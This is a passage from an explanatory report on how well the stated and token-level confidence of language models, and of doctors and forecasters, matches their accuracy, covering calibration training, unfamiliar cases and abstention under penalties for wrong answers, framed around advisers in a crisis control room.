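| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also improved discrimination, so the model had not just learned to state its average accuracy every time.

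Training for correctness alone reduced ECE only because it made the model more accurate. The model answered 63% of the factual questions correctly, and its ECE of 0.37 is what it would have scored by always claiming to be 100% sure. Nearly all its stated confidence levels were between 90% and 100%, and their AUROC of 0.50 means they were no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

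The comparison is slightly unfair to the correctness-only model, because its training never required it to state any confidence, and the researchers had to add a sentence to its output prompting it for a number. But the average token probability of its answers was nearly as badly calibrated as its stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.36. Those token probabilities still carried useful information about the model's errors on the factual questions, where their AUROC was 0.72, but it was only 0.52 on the mathematics problems.

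Part of the gain came from having the model analyze its own uncertainty in writing before it stated its confidence. By itself, this analysis lowered the correctness-only model's ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. When Damani and colleagues removed the analysis from the model with the calibration reward, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but the average reply shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The shorter version might suit an operator with little time or computing power.

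Rewarding the model for admitting ignorance worked less well. The researchers trained another version with 1 point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. This version learned whether to answer but not how to distinguish 60% confidence from 90%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31 when it had to answer every question and state its confidence.

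The calibration reward also worked on other models, though not equally well. In OLMo-2-7B, ECE on the factual questions was 0.38 with correctness training and 0.09 with the combined reward. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23. Later papers build on the idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score, but also uses the confidence the model states while reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its confidence both before and after reasoning, which could help an operator decide whether to wait for an answer. In the paper's comparison of several such methods, CALIBER offered the best trade-off in a 7-billion-parameter model and was among the methods with the lowest ECE in a 30-billion-parameter one.

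### Before, during and after reasoning

The point at which a model's confidence is measured can matter as much as the training method. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, July 2026) compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. In supervised training, the model copied correct solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for correct final answers. In distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probability for each next token.

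The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model concentrated its probability on a few possible next tokens. This number isn't a probability of being right, so their study measures discrimination, although they call it calibration. They first tested whether confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve. They then had it write many solutions to each problem, and compared a majority vote among all the solutions with a vote among the most confident tenth.

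| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident tenth votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence was a good way to choose among finished solutions, but its confidence before reasoning was worse than chance at predicting success. The AUROC was 0.32, which means the model tended to be more confident about problems it would go on to fail. Two of the four test sets had only 30 problems each, so chance could have strongly affected their results, but the AUROC was even lower, at 0.26, on the largest set, which had 500 problems. A crisis team that referred questions to a human expert when this model's initial confidence was low would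 tend to refer the ones the model would get right.

Distillation had the opposite effect. The model's early confidence was informative, but towards the end of a solution it became more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Supervised training gave the best confidence signal during reasoning. When the researchers cut off solutions whose confidence fell too low, the supervised model's accuracy on one competition rose from 19% to 27% while using only 30% of the tokens. Using fewer tokens could help when time is short.

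Li and colleagues improved several results by using confidence only from the part of a solution where it had proved reliable. For the distilled model, this was the first 60% of the solution. They chose these parts using one of the four test sets, so the gains on that set may be overstated. Because the study used a single model and only mathematics, other models may well follow a different pattern.

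*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) investigates why reasoning models are so often certain of their final answer. The researchers tested three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on commonsense questions and on judging whether a user's request is safe. Before training the models with reinforcement learning, they sampled 64 answers to each question. Depending on the model and task, between 95% and nearly 100% of these answers had a token probability above 99%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour a model already shows, and these models almost never answered with moderate confidence.

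They then replaced the model's reasoning about a question with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite answer. The model switched its answer in at least 92% of cases and was usually still almost certain. A token probability that follows a chain of reasoning therefore shows how clearly the answer follows from the reasoning, but is weak evidence of whether the reasoning is sound. A model that concludes from a faulty sensor reading that an alarm is real may give the word "real" a probability of 99%.

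To correct this, Yaldiz and colleagues changed how the model learns its final answer. When the answer is right, training pushes its probability towards 100%. When it is wrong, training pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all the options. The rest of the reasoning still learns from the usual reward for correctness. These are the results for the largest model on the commonsense questions:

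| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| Modified reinforcement learning | 82.4% | 0.106 |

The modified method kept some of the extra accuracy and removed about a quarter of the calibration error. It did better on the safety task, cutting the same model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.071 with almost no change in accuracy.

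Supervised training gave the best calibration in Yaldiz and colleagues' study, but in Tülu 3 it doubled the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, probably because the models learned to copy different things. Yaldiz and colleagues trained their models to give a single correct option, without reasoning, on the same kind of question they later tested, so the logarithmic penalty directly rewarded calibration. Tülu 3 learned from about 940,000 examples of many kinds, most of which would have taught it little about how often its trivia answers are right. The Qwen3 models that Yaldiz and colleagues call base models also had more room to improve, because they appear to have been post-trained versions that were already very overconfident.

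### Is post-training to blame?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that post-training damages calibration because developers optimise what they measure and generally don't measure calibration. The experiments with calibration rewards support this explanation, since they improved models' calibration. The evidence of damage is strongest for the token probabilities of open models trained on preferences or correct results. It is much weaker for stated confidence, because base models are already poor at stating their confidence.

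Post-training can harm a model's calibration without destroying the information that calibration relies on. Miao and Ungar found that a pattern of activations linked to confidence in base models could still raise or lower stated confidence in the post-trained versions. This suggests that some overconfidence comes from how a model reports its confidence.

Much less is known about current commercial models. In the 200-question test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 were fairly well calibrated, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident. Companies post-train all such models before release, so good calibration can survive post-training or result from it. Outsiders can't tell which without testing the base versions too. The sharp fall in guessing between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may also reflect a change in post-training, but it doesn't show what changed.

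A crisis team therefore can't judge a model's calibration from its accuracy or from the record of an earlier version. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, two versions of one model differed by less than a percentage point in accuracy on the factual questions, but one had an ECE of 0.37 and the other 0.03. A routine update could change calibration by that much, for better or worse, and users who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice. The team would have to test each new version's confidence before relying on it.

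## Does overconfidence grow on hard and unfamiliar cases?

Overconfidence usually grows as questions get harder, in both people and language models, because confidence falls less than accuracy does. Unfamiliar cases have a less predictable effect. They can make a person or model underconfident as well as overconfident, and a correction that works on familiar cases can worsen calibration on new ones. The evidence comes from quizzes, medical images, benchmarks and forecasts, so it covers the unfamiliarity of a crisis but not the danger or stress.

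### The hard-easy effect in people

In a typical experiment, people answer a question such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, then state their confidence on a scale from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. According to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

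People may be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones because they don't notice how hard a question is, but Erev et al. (1994) argued in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that random error in what people report can produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose an adviser is privately 60% sure of her verdicts on hard alarms and 90% sure on easy ones, and she is right exactly that often. When she reports her confidence, she misses by 20 points, upwards or downwards with equal chance, except that the scale stops at 50% and 100%. On hard alarms she says 80% half the time and 50% the other half, so her average is 65%, which is 5 points too high. On easy alarms she says 70% or 100% equally often, so her average is 85%, which is 5 points too low.

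The same adviser can look both overconfident and underconfident. Her average confidence on the easy alarms is lower than her accuracy, but when she says she is 100% sure, she is right only 90% of the time.

Luck adds to the effect. Someone who is always 75% sure, and is right 75% of the time in the long run, might get 16 out of 20 right on one quiz and 14 out of 20 on the next. They would look underconfident by 5 points on the first quiz, which would seem easy, and overconfident by 5 points on the second, which would seem hard.

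Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, works out when the effect must appear. If $d$ is the share of right answers on a test and $f$ is average confidence, overconfidence is $f - d$, and across many tests

$$\text{cov}(d,\, f-d) = \text{sd}(d)\,\bigl[\text{sd}(f)\,\text{corr}(d,f) - \text{sd}(d)\bigr].$$

A negative value means that overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, which is the hard-easy effect. The bracket is negative whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Merkle concludes that nearly everyone, from perfect judges to people who pick their confidence at random, will show the effect in realistic tests, so researchers can't learn from it how people arrive at their confidence.

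When Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of general knowledge and controlled for random error and the limits of the confidence scale, the effect almost disappeared. Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use the word differently from the psychologists who first studied it. In a control room, what matters is whether the error will recur. An adviser who was merely unlucky on hard alarms needs no correction, but one who reports her confidence carelessly will mislead people about the next hard alarm too, even if her private judgment is sound.

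### Skin diseases and chest X-rays

Doctors seem to show the same pattern. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues as evidence that clinicians are poorly calibrated, and more so on difficult cases. Two experiments with trainees measured the effect.

Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, 2019) had 61 final-year medical students in Brazil diagnose 12 skin conditions, including leprosy and melanoma, from photographs. The students were 68% confident and 69% right on the six easier images, but 56% confident and only 20% right on the six harder ones. The researchers sorted the images by these same students' accuracy, so the harder half may include some that looked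 easy but resembled the wrong disease.

About half the students had first spent three and a half minutes listing the evidence for and against their diagnosis and two alternatives. The others searched for medical terms in a word puzzle. Reflection made students more accurate overall (50% against 38%), but it didn't make them less overconfident on the harder images, where the reflection group was overconfident by 37 points and the puzzle group by 35.

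Staal and colleagues tried feedback instead, giving 125 Dutch medical interns 20 chest X-rays to diagnose. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis was right, and a third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation. All the interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. They rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers multiplied these ratings by ten to compare them with accuracy.

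| Feedback | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 49% |
| Right or wrong | 64% | 65% |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 64% | 68% |

Feedback removed the average overconfidence by making interns more accurate, not by making them more modest. It also made an intern's average confidence a better guide to that intern's accuracy, with the share of variation explained rising from 5% to 12% for simple feedback and 19% for explanations. (The researchers call this calibration, but it is closer to discrimination.)

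That improvement came from the easy X-rays, where the share rose from 6% to 22% with explanations. On the difficult ones, it was 1% or 2% in every group. But the final test included only two difficult X-rays, so an intern could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. Even interns who judged themselves well would have shown a weak relationship between their judgments and their scores, so it's too early to conclude that feedback can't help with difficult cases.

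### Predicting when someone will die

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 for the hard-easy effect, using six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging a set of answers, about half of them deliberately false. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

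These question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers designed a task called LifeEval in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, the correct probability is

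$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex and present age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. Both come from American mortality tables. Accuracy is therefore a calculated probability instead of a count of right answers, which means that lucky and unlucky quizzes can't create a hard-easy effect here.

With the 1-year margin, the models gave an average probability of 34.2% when the correct figure was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, they said 80.5% when the correct figure was 92.0%. The change in confidence as a share of the change in accuracy was

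$$\frac{80.5 - 34.2}{92.0 - 9.6} = \frac{46.3}{82.4} \approx 0.56.$$

Confidence moved in the right direction but only 56% as far as it should have. Random reporting errors are unlikely to explain this, because they mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions. The bottom of the scale cuts off some errors, but those would have to be enormous to add 25 points to the average.

The same calculation for the trainee doctors gives lower figures:

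| | Accuracy, easy to hard | Confidence, easy to hard | Fall in confidence as a share of fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students, skin images | 69% to 20% | 68% to 56% | 24% |
| Medical interns, X-rays | 65% to 40% | 63% to 54% | 37% |
| 11 models, LifeEval | 92% to 10% | 81% to 34% | 56% |

This doesn't show that models handle difficulty better than doctors. Every LifeEval question stated its margin, which indicated how hard the question was, and doctors diagnosing a rash from a photograph have no such information.

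The average for the 11 models also hides a large difference between the five that their makers sold as reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-o3, and the six ordinary chat models:

| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with correct probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
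| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Both groups knew about equally well when people die, since even the best possible guesses would have scored only 56.8%. They differed in how much they adjusted their confidence. In the last row, a value of 1 means that confidence didn't respond to difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so it was about as confident of guessing within a year as within twenty. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05, while DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, scored 0.78.

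Michael and colleagues compare the reasoning models' advantage to the benefit people often get from considering why they might be wrong. But they told all the models to reason step by step, so the advantage can't come simply from writing out reasoning first. The chat models also included older and smaller ones. Among the Brazilian students, a similar exercise improved the diagnoses without eliminating the overconfidence.

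### Hard cases that look ordinary

LifeEval questions can be very hard, but their subject is familiar to the models, whose training data included a great deal about how long people live and may even have included the mortality tables. A coin toss is also hard to predict but familiar. Nobody can call one correctly more than half the time, yet almost everyone is perfectly calibrated about it because they know the odds are even.

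An adviser can lower her confidence when she notices signs of difficulty, such as a blurred image or a missing report. An unfamiliar case, such as an alarm from a new type of sensor, may have no such signs, so she may be as confident as usual without knowing that her experience no longer applies.

Unfamiliar cases also undermine the standard repair for miscalibration, which is to compare past confidence with past results and adjust. One common method is temperature scaling. For a yes-or-no question, it replaces the stated probability $p$ with $p'$ according to

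$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where the analyst chooses the temperature $T$ that fits the record best. Suppose a model's 90% verdicts have been right 75% of the time. A temperature of 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1, and so turns 90% into 75%, which is correct. Now suppose new sensors arrive, and the model's 90% verdicts are right only 40% of the time. The correction still gives 75%. No other temperature would repair it either, because a probability above 50% stays above 50% whatever the value of $T$.

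A more flexible correction could map 90% to any figure, but it would still take that figure from the old cases. It works on new ones only if

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence}) = P_{\text{old}}(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence}),$$

and an operator can't check this until the results of some new cases are in.

### Correcting confidence without an answer key

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, offer a partial workaround for this problem. They ask a model each of several hundred questions twice and note whether the two answers agree. Then they adjust the model's confidence to match the rate of agreement among answers with similar confidence. This doesn't require knowing which answers are right, so an operator could refit the correction to new cases before learning how they turned out.

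The basic version adjusts token probabilities. A fuller version first learns to predict agreement from the model's activations. The researchers tested both on up to nine open models, using new questions from the same set and questions from other sets. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE).

| Questions | Uncorrected | Basic version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, same set | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
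| Maths, other languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Maths, different set | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Facts and science, same set | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| Facts and science, different set | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

The basic version of the correction more than halved the error on familiar maths problems, but it did worse than no correction on a different set of maths problems. The fuller version did better on the new set but lost most of its benefit. Both versions still helped when the language changed or when the new questions were about facts and science. A crisis might bring a much bigger change than a switch from one set of maths problems to another.

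Agreement also has a weakness that refitting wouldn't cure. If $\bar{s}$ is the average rate of agreement among answers given with confidence $c$, then

$$|P(\text{right} \mid c) - c| \;\le\; |\bar{s} - c| + |P(\text{right} \mid c) - \bar{s}|.$$

The method reduces only the first term on the right. The second term is large when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. An unfamiliar alarm that closely resembles a familiar one could well produce that kind of error, and the correction would then raise confidence in the wrong answer.

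### Trained on maths, tested on something else

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence during training might generalize better than correcting its confidence afterwards. *CALIBER* tests this with two models trained to state their confidence using only mathematics problems with numerical answers. The researchers then tested the models on trivia (TriviaQA), difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA) and short factual questions that were extremely hard for both models (SimpleQA).

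| | 7B model: accuracy | ECE | 30B model: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78.0% | 0.028 | 81.7% | 0.022 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 57.0% | 0.111 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 58.0% | 0.025 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 4.9% | 0.399 |

The maths results look slightly better than they should, because the researchers used the same test to choose which stage of training to report. Even so, the calibration error on SimpleQA was 10 to 18 times as large as on maths. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was about 35% for one and 45% for the other, on questions they got right 5% of the time. The smaller model's Brier score was 0.163, worse than the 0.048 it would have scored by giving 5% confidence on every question.

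The training still improved calibration. Versions of these models trained only to be correct had ECEs of 0.789 and 0.942 on SimpleQA. The version with an ECE of 0.942 was almost certain of nearly every wrong answer.

The larger model's results also help to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. It was right about equally often on TriviaQA and GPQA, but its calibration error was more than four times as large on TriviaQA, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Perhaps its calibration on maths problems carried over better to GPQA because working through a science question is more like solving a maths problem than recalling a fact is. But GPQA has only 198 questions, and the smaller model showed no such gap.

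Unfamiliar cases can also make confidence far too low. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before they answer, a method called CoCA. They compared it with a probe, a small separate program that uses a model's activations to predict whether it will answer correctly. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two had similar errors on maths problems, 0.10 for CoCA and 0.12 for the probe. On programming tasks, CoCA's error rose to 0.16 and the probe's to 0.71.

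The model solved 77% of those programming tasks, so overconfidence could account for at most 23 points of the probe's error, and the rest must have been underconfidence. An operator who relied on the probe to decide which programs to check by hand would have checked many that worked.

The researchers suspect that such probes learn superficial features of the training questions, such as what a difficult maths problem looks like. CoCA didn't always do better, though. On factual questions, the same model's error was 0.26 with CoCA and 0.21 with the probe, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model's error was 0.09 with CoCA and 0.46 with the probe. Nobody could have predicted these results from the maths scores, which were nearly identical throughout. CoCA has one clear advantage for urgent work, which is that it gives its estimate after about ten tokens, before the model begins its answer.

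### Forecasting progress in AI

People also have to judge situations where their track records are a poor guide, such as recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic.

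Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous one by the end of 2027 at 7%. He also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult math, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

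Most of these comparisons measure accuracy, not calibration. A median forecast of 2054 shows what the researchers thought most likely but not how sure they were. Someone whose range ran from 2026 to 2100 might have been well calibrated. Todd's 7% is a probability, but one event can't show whether it was a bad estimate, just as failing to predict one missile deployment couldn't show that Sherman Kent's board was poorly calibrated.

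Todd's own ranges come closer to a test of calibration. By his count, three of his five forecasts were within his range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If the questions were unrelated, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 8% of the time with 90% ranges and 26% of the time with 80% ranges. But two of the three successes were forecasts for the end of 2026, which was still two months away. The questions were also closely related. Forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue tend to fail together when AI improves faster than expected, so a long list of misses may reflect little more than one underestimate of AI progress.

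Other forecasts from the period did better or erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, close to the actual 40.7%, although the median for a test of computer hacking was 20 points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, which they later revised to about 75%.

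Todd's explanation of his early misses suggests a mistake advisers could easily make in a crisis. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last or progress would return to its older, slower trend, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. A number in the middle can be wrong whichever trend continues. If one report implies 100 casualties and another implies 10,000, an adviser who can't tell which is true should give both figures and a probability for each. An estimate of 5,000 with a narrow range would hide that the reports point to either 100 or 10,000.

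## Do models respond to stakes, missing facts and pressure?

Most of the language models researchers have tested keep answering when a prompt says that mistakes will be heavily penalized, even when they would do better to say "I don't know". Their stated confidence also hardly changes, which is appropriate because a penalty for mistakes is not evidence about the answer. However, criticism, repetition and persuasion can change a model's confidence without adding any evidence. The stakes in these experiments were points on a test, and a prompt that applies pressure does not put a model under stress in the human sense.

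### What stakes should change

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed sets the penalty for a wrong answer to match a chosen confidence threshold, but the threshold can also be calculated from the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining scores 0, an adviser should answer only if her chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The threshold is 50% when the penalty is 1 point, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. An adviser who is 95% sure should answer when the penalty is 10 points, because she would gain 0.45 points on average. With the same confidence, she should abstain when the penalty is 100 points, because answering would lose her 4.05 points on average.

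Such a rule gives a model an incentive, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that it doesn't ensure the model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

A score of zero for abstaining assumes that somebody else can take over, but in a control room at night there may be nobody. If abstaining loses $a$ points, the confidence threshold for answering falls to $(\lambda - a)/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 10 for a mistake and 5 for abstaining, the adviser should answer whenever she is more than about 45% sure.

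### Penalties of up to 100 points

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow this rule. They let ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, answer or abstain, and told them the penalty for a mistake, which ranged from a fraction of a point to 100 points. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (extremely hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

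Average stated confidence and its calibration stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose, but the models kept answering almost every question. On the two harder sets, their average scores fell far below zero, the score they would have gotten by never answering.

The researchers then calculated how the models would have scored if someone had discarded every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. The table shows average scores for two of the models across penalties of 10 and above. Scores are divided by $1+\lambda$, so a wrong answer subtracts between 0.91 and 0.99 and a right one adds at most 0.09.

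| | Average confidence | ECE | Score by its own choices | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 89% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 95% | 0.066 | −0.063 | +0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano, Humanity's Last Exam | 51% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-nano, GPQA | 68% | 0.089 | −0.274 | 0.000 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, applying the threshold removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Flash's loss, but the model would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The rule can't lose on average if confidence is calibrated, so the remaining loss comes from overconfidence, which the published figures let us estimate roughly. The model's choices matched the rule on about 40% of questions, and it rarely abstained, so about 40% of its answers must have met the threshold of 91% confidence. A score of −0.169 means that at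 least 17% of all questions received a wrong answer that met the threshold. So more than 40% of the answers that met it were wrong, while calibrated confidence would allow at most 9%.

GPT-5-nano was almost as badly calibrated on the same exam, but applying the threshold eliminated nearly all its losses because its stated confidence seldom reached 91%. The threshold would also have removed nearly all its answers, making the model useless. On GPQA, its choices about whether to answer matched the rule only 0.5% of the time. It answered nearly every question when, given its stated confidence, it should have answered almost none.

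The standard prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged models to answer rather than abstain. But Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, and it made almost no difference.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same pattern in 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. With penalties from 1 to 100 points, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Models that reason at length were no better at this than the others.

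### Confidence does affect whether a model answers

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that a model's confidence strongly influences what it does, despite what these results might suggest. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions without the option to abstain, and measured its confidence by token probability, corrected with temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

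GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those where its confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and it shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers raised or lowered the confidence of another model, Gemma 3 27B, by altering its activations. Gemma abstained on 28% of questions when its activations were unaltered, 67% when its confidence was lowered and 7% when it was raised. About two-thirds of the effect came from the shift in confidence, and most of the rest came from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

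The model's stated confidence also predicted whether it would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. This fits Kumaran's separate finding that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer.

### A threshold that hardly moves

Both sets of results can be true if models abstain whenever their confidence is below a threshold $T$ that depends on the wording of the prompt but not on the penalty $\lambda$. A model's abstention rate would then be the same at every penalty, as Wang and colleagues found. GPT-5-nano's threshold in their test was probably well below 50%, because it answered nearly everything although its confidence on the hardest questions averaged 51%. By contrast, GPT-4o's threshold was 77% under a prompt that urged caution.

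Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the prompt's wording and its stated confidence threshold separately. The main experiment used 500 factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention (−0.8 percentage points). Without the line, the higher threshold made models abstain slightly less often.

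A model that already abstains on more than 90% of questions has little room to become more cautious. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and the higher threshold raised those rates by at most 3.4 points. The jump from 20% to 91% was mainly a response to an instruction about format, so it doesn't show that the models understood the stakes.

Larger models do respond somewhat. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given figure, and it abstained more as the figure rose. Their fitted formula puts the model's actual threshold at about 60% when the instruction said 10%, 82% when it said 50%, and 99% when it said 80%. The threshold rose only about half as far as instructed, and the model was too cautious throughout. Moon also describes a case study in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes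 hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in which four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. All four still scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by never answering.

So a completely fixed threshold is too simple an explanation, at least for large models. The form of the instruction may matter. GPT-4o was given its threshold and told to estimate its confidence before answering, while the models in Wang and colleagues' test had to work out that a penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%.

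Models seem able to do the arithmetic on payoffs but often don't apply it to their own answers. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 in an extreme case where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of hard science questions. When given the same payoffs as a pure gamble, with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

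Moon found a similar gap after giving models the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

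### Moving the decision outside the model

If models struggle to combine confidence with stakes, an operator can split the task into separate requests. Wu and colleagues used three, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence, and then decided whether the answer was worth the risk. With 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o's average score on the science questions rose from −3.21 to −0.05. The average across all six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31, which is still worse than refusing every question. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt brought almost no benefit.

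The operator can also apply the threshold directly instead of asking the model to decide whether to answer. This guarantees that a higher threshold never lets more answers through, but the results depend on how accurate the confidence figures are. Moon corrected the models' true-or-false token probabilities using questions with known answers, and let through only answers above the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this worked better than asking the models to abstain. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure subjects, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than never answering. A new kind of alarm could cause the same failure, and the operator would see only that the system was following its rule.

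Training can also make models more cautious. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model on competition mathematics with different penalties for wrong answers. The copy trained with no penalty got 11.4% of problems wrong. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34%, and 96% of the answers it gave were right. But a single model trained on several penalties, with the current one stated in the prompt, responded only weakly to it. A control room might therefore need one model for routine alarms and another for dangerous ones. Too large a penalty can make a model abstain on everything, as happened with one trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20.

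Many of the models in these studies are older or much smaller than today's best. Some newer ones clearly abstain more by default, such as Gemini 4 Argon, which left half of Artificial Analysis's factual questions without a full answer. This shows that its threshold for answering is cautious, but not whether that threshold rises with the stakes, because the benchmark doesn't vary the penalty for wrong answers.

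### When the right answer is missing

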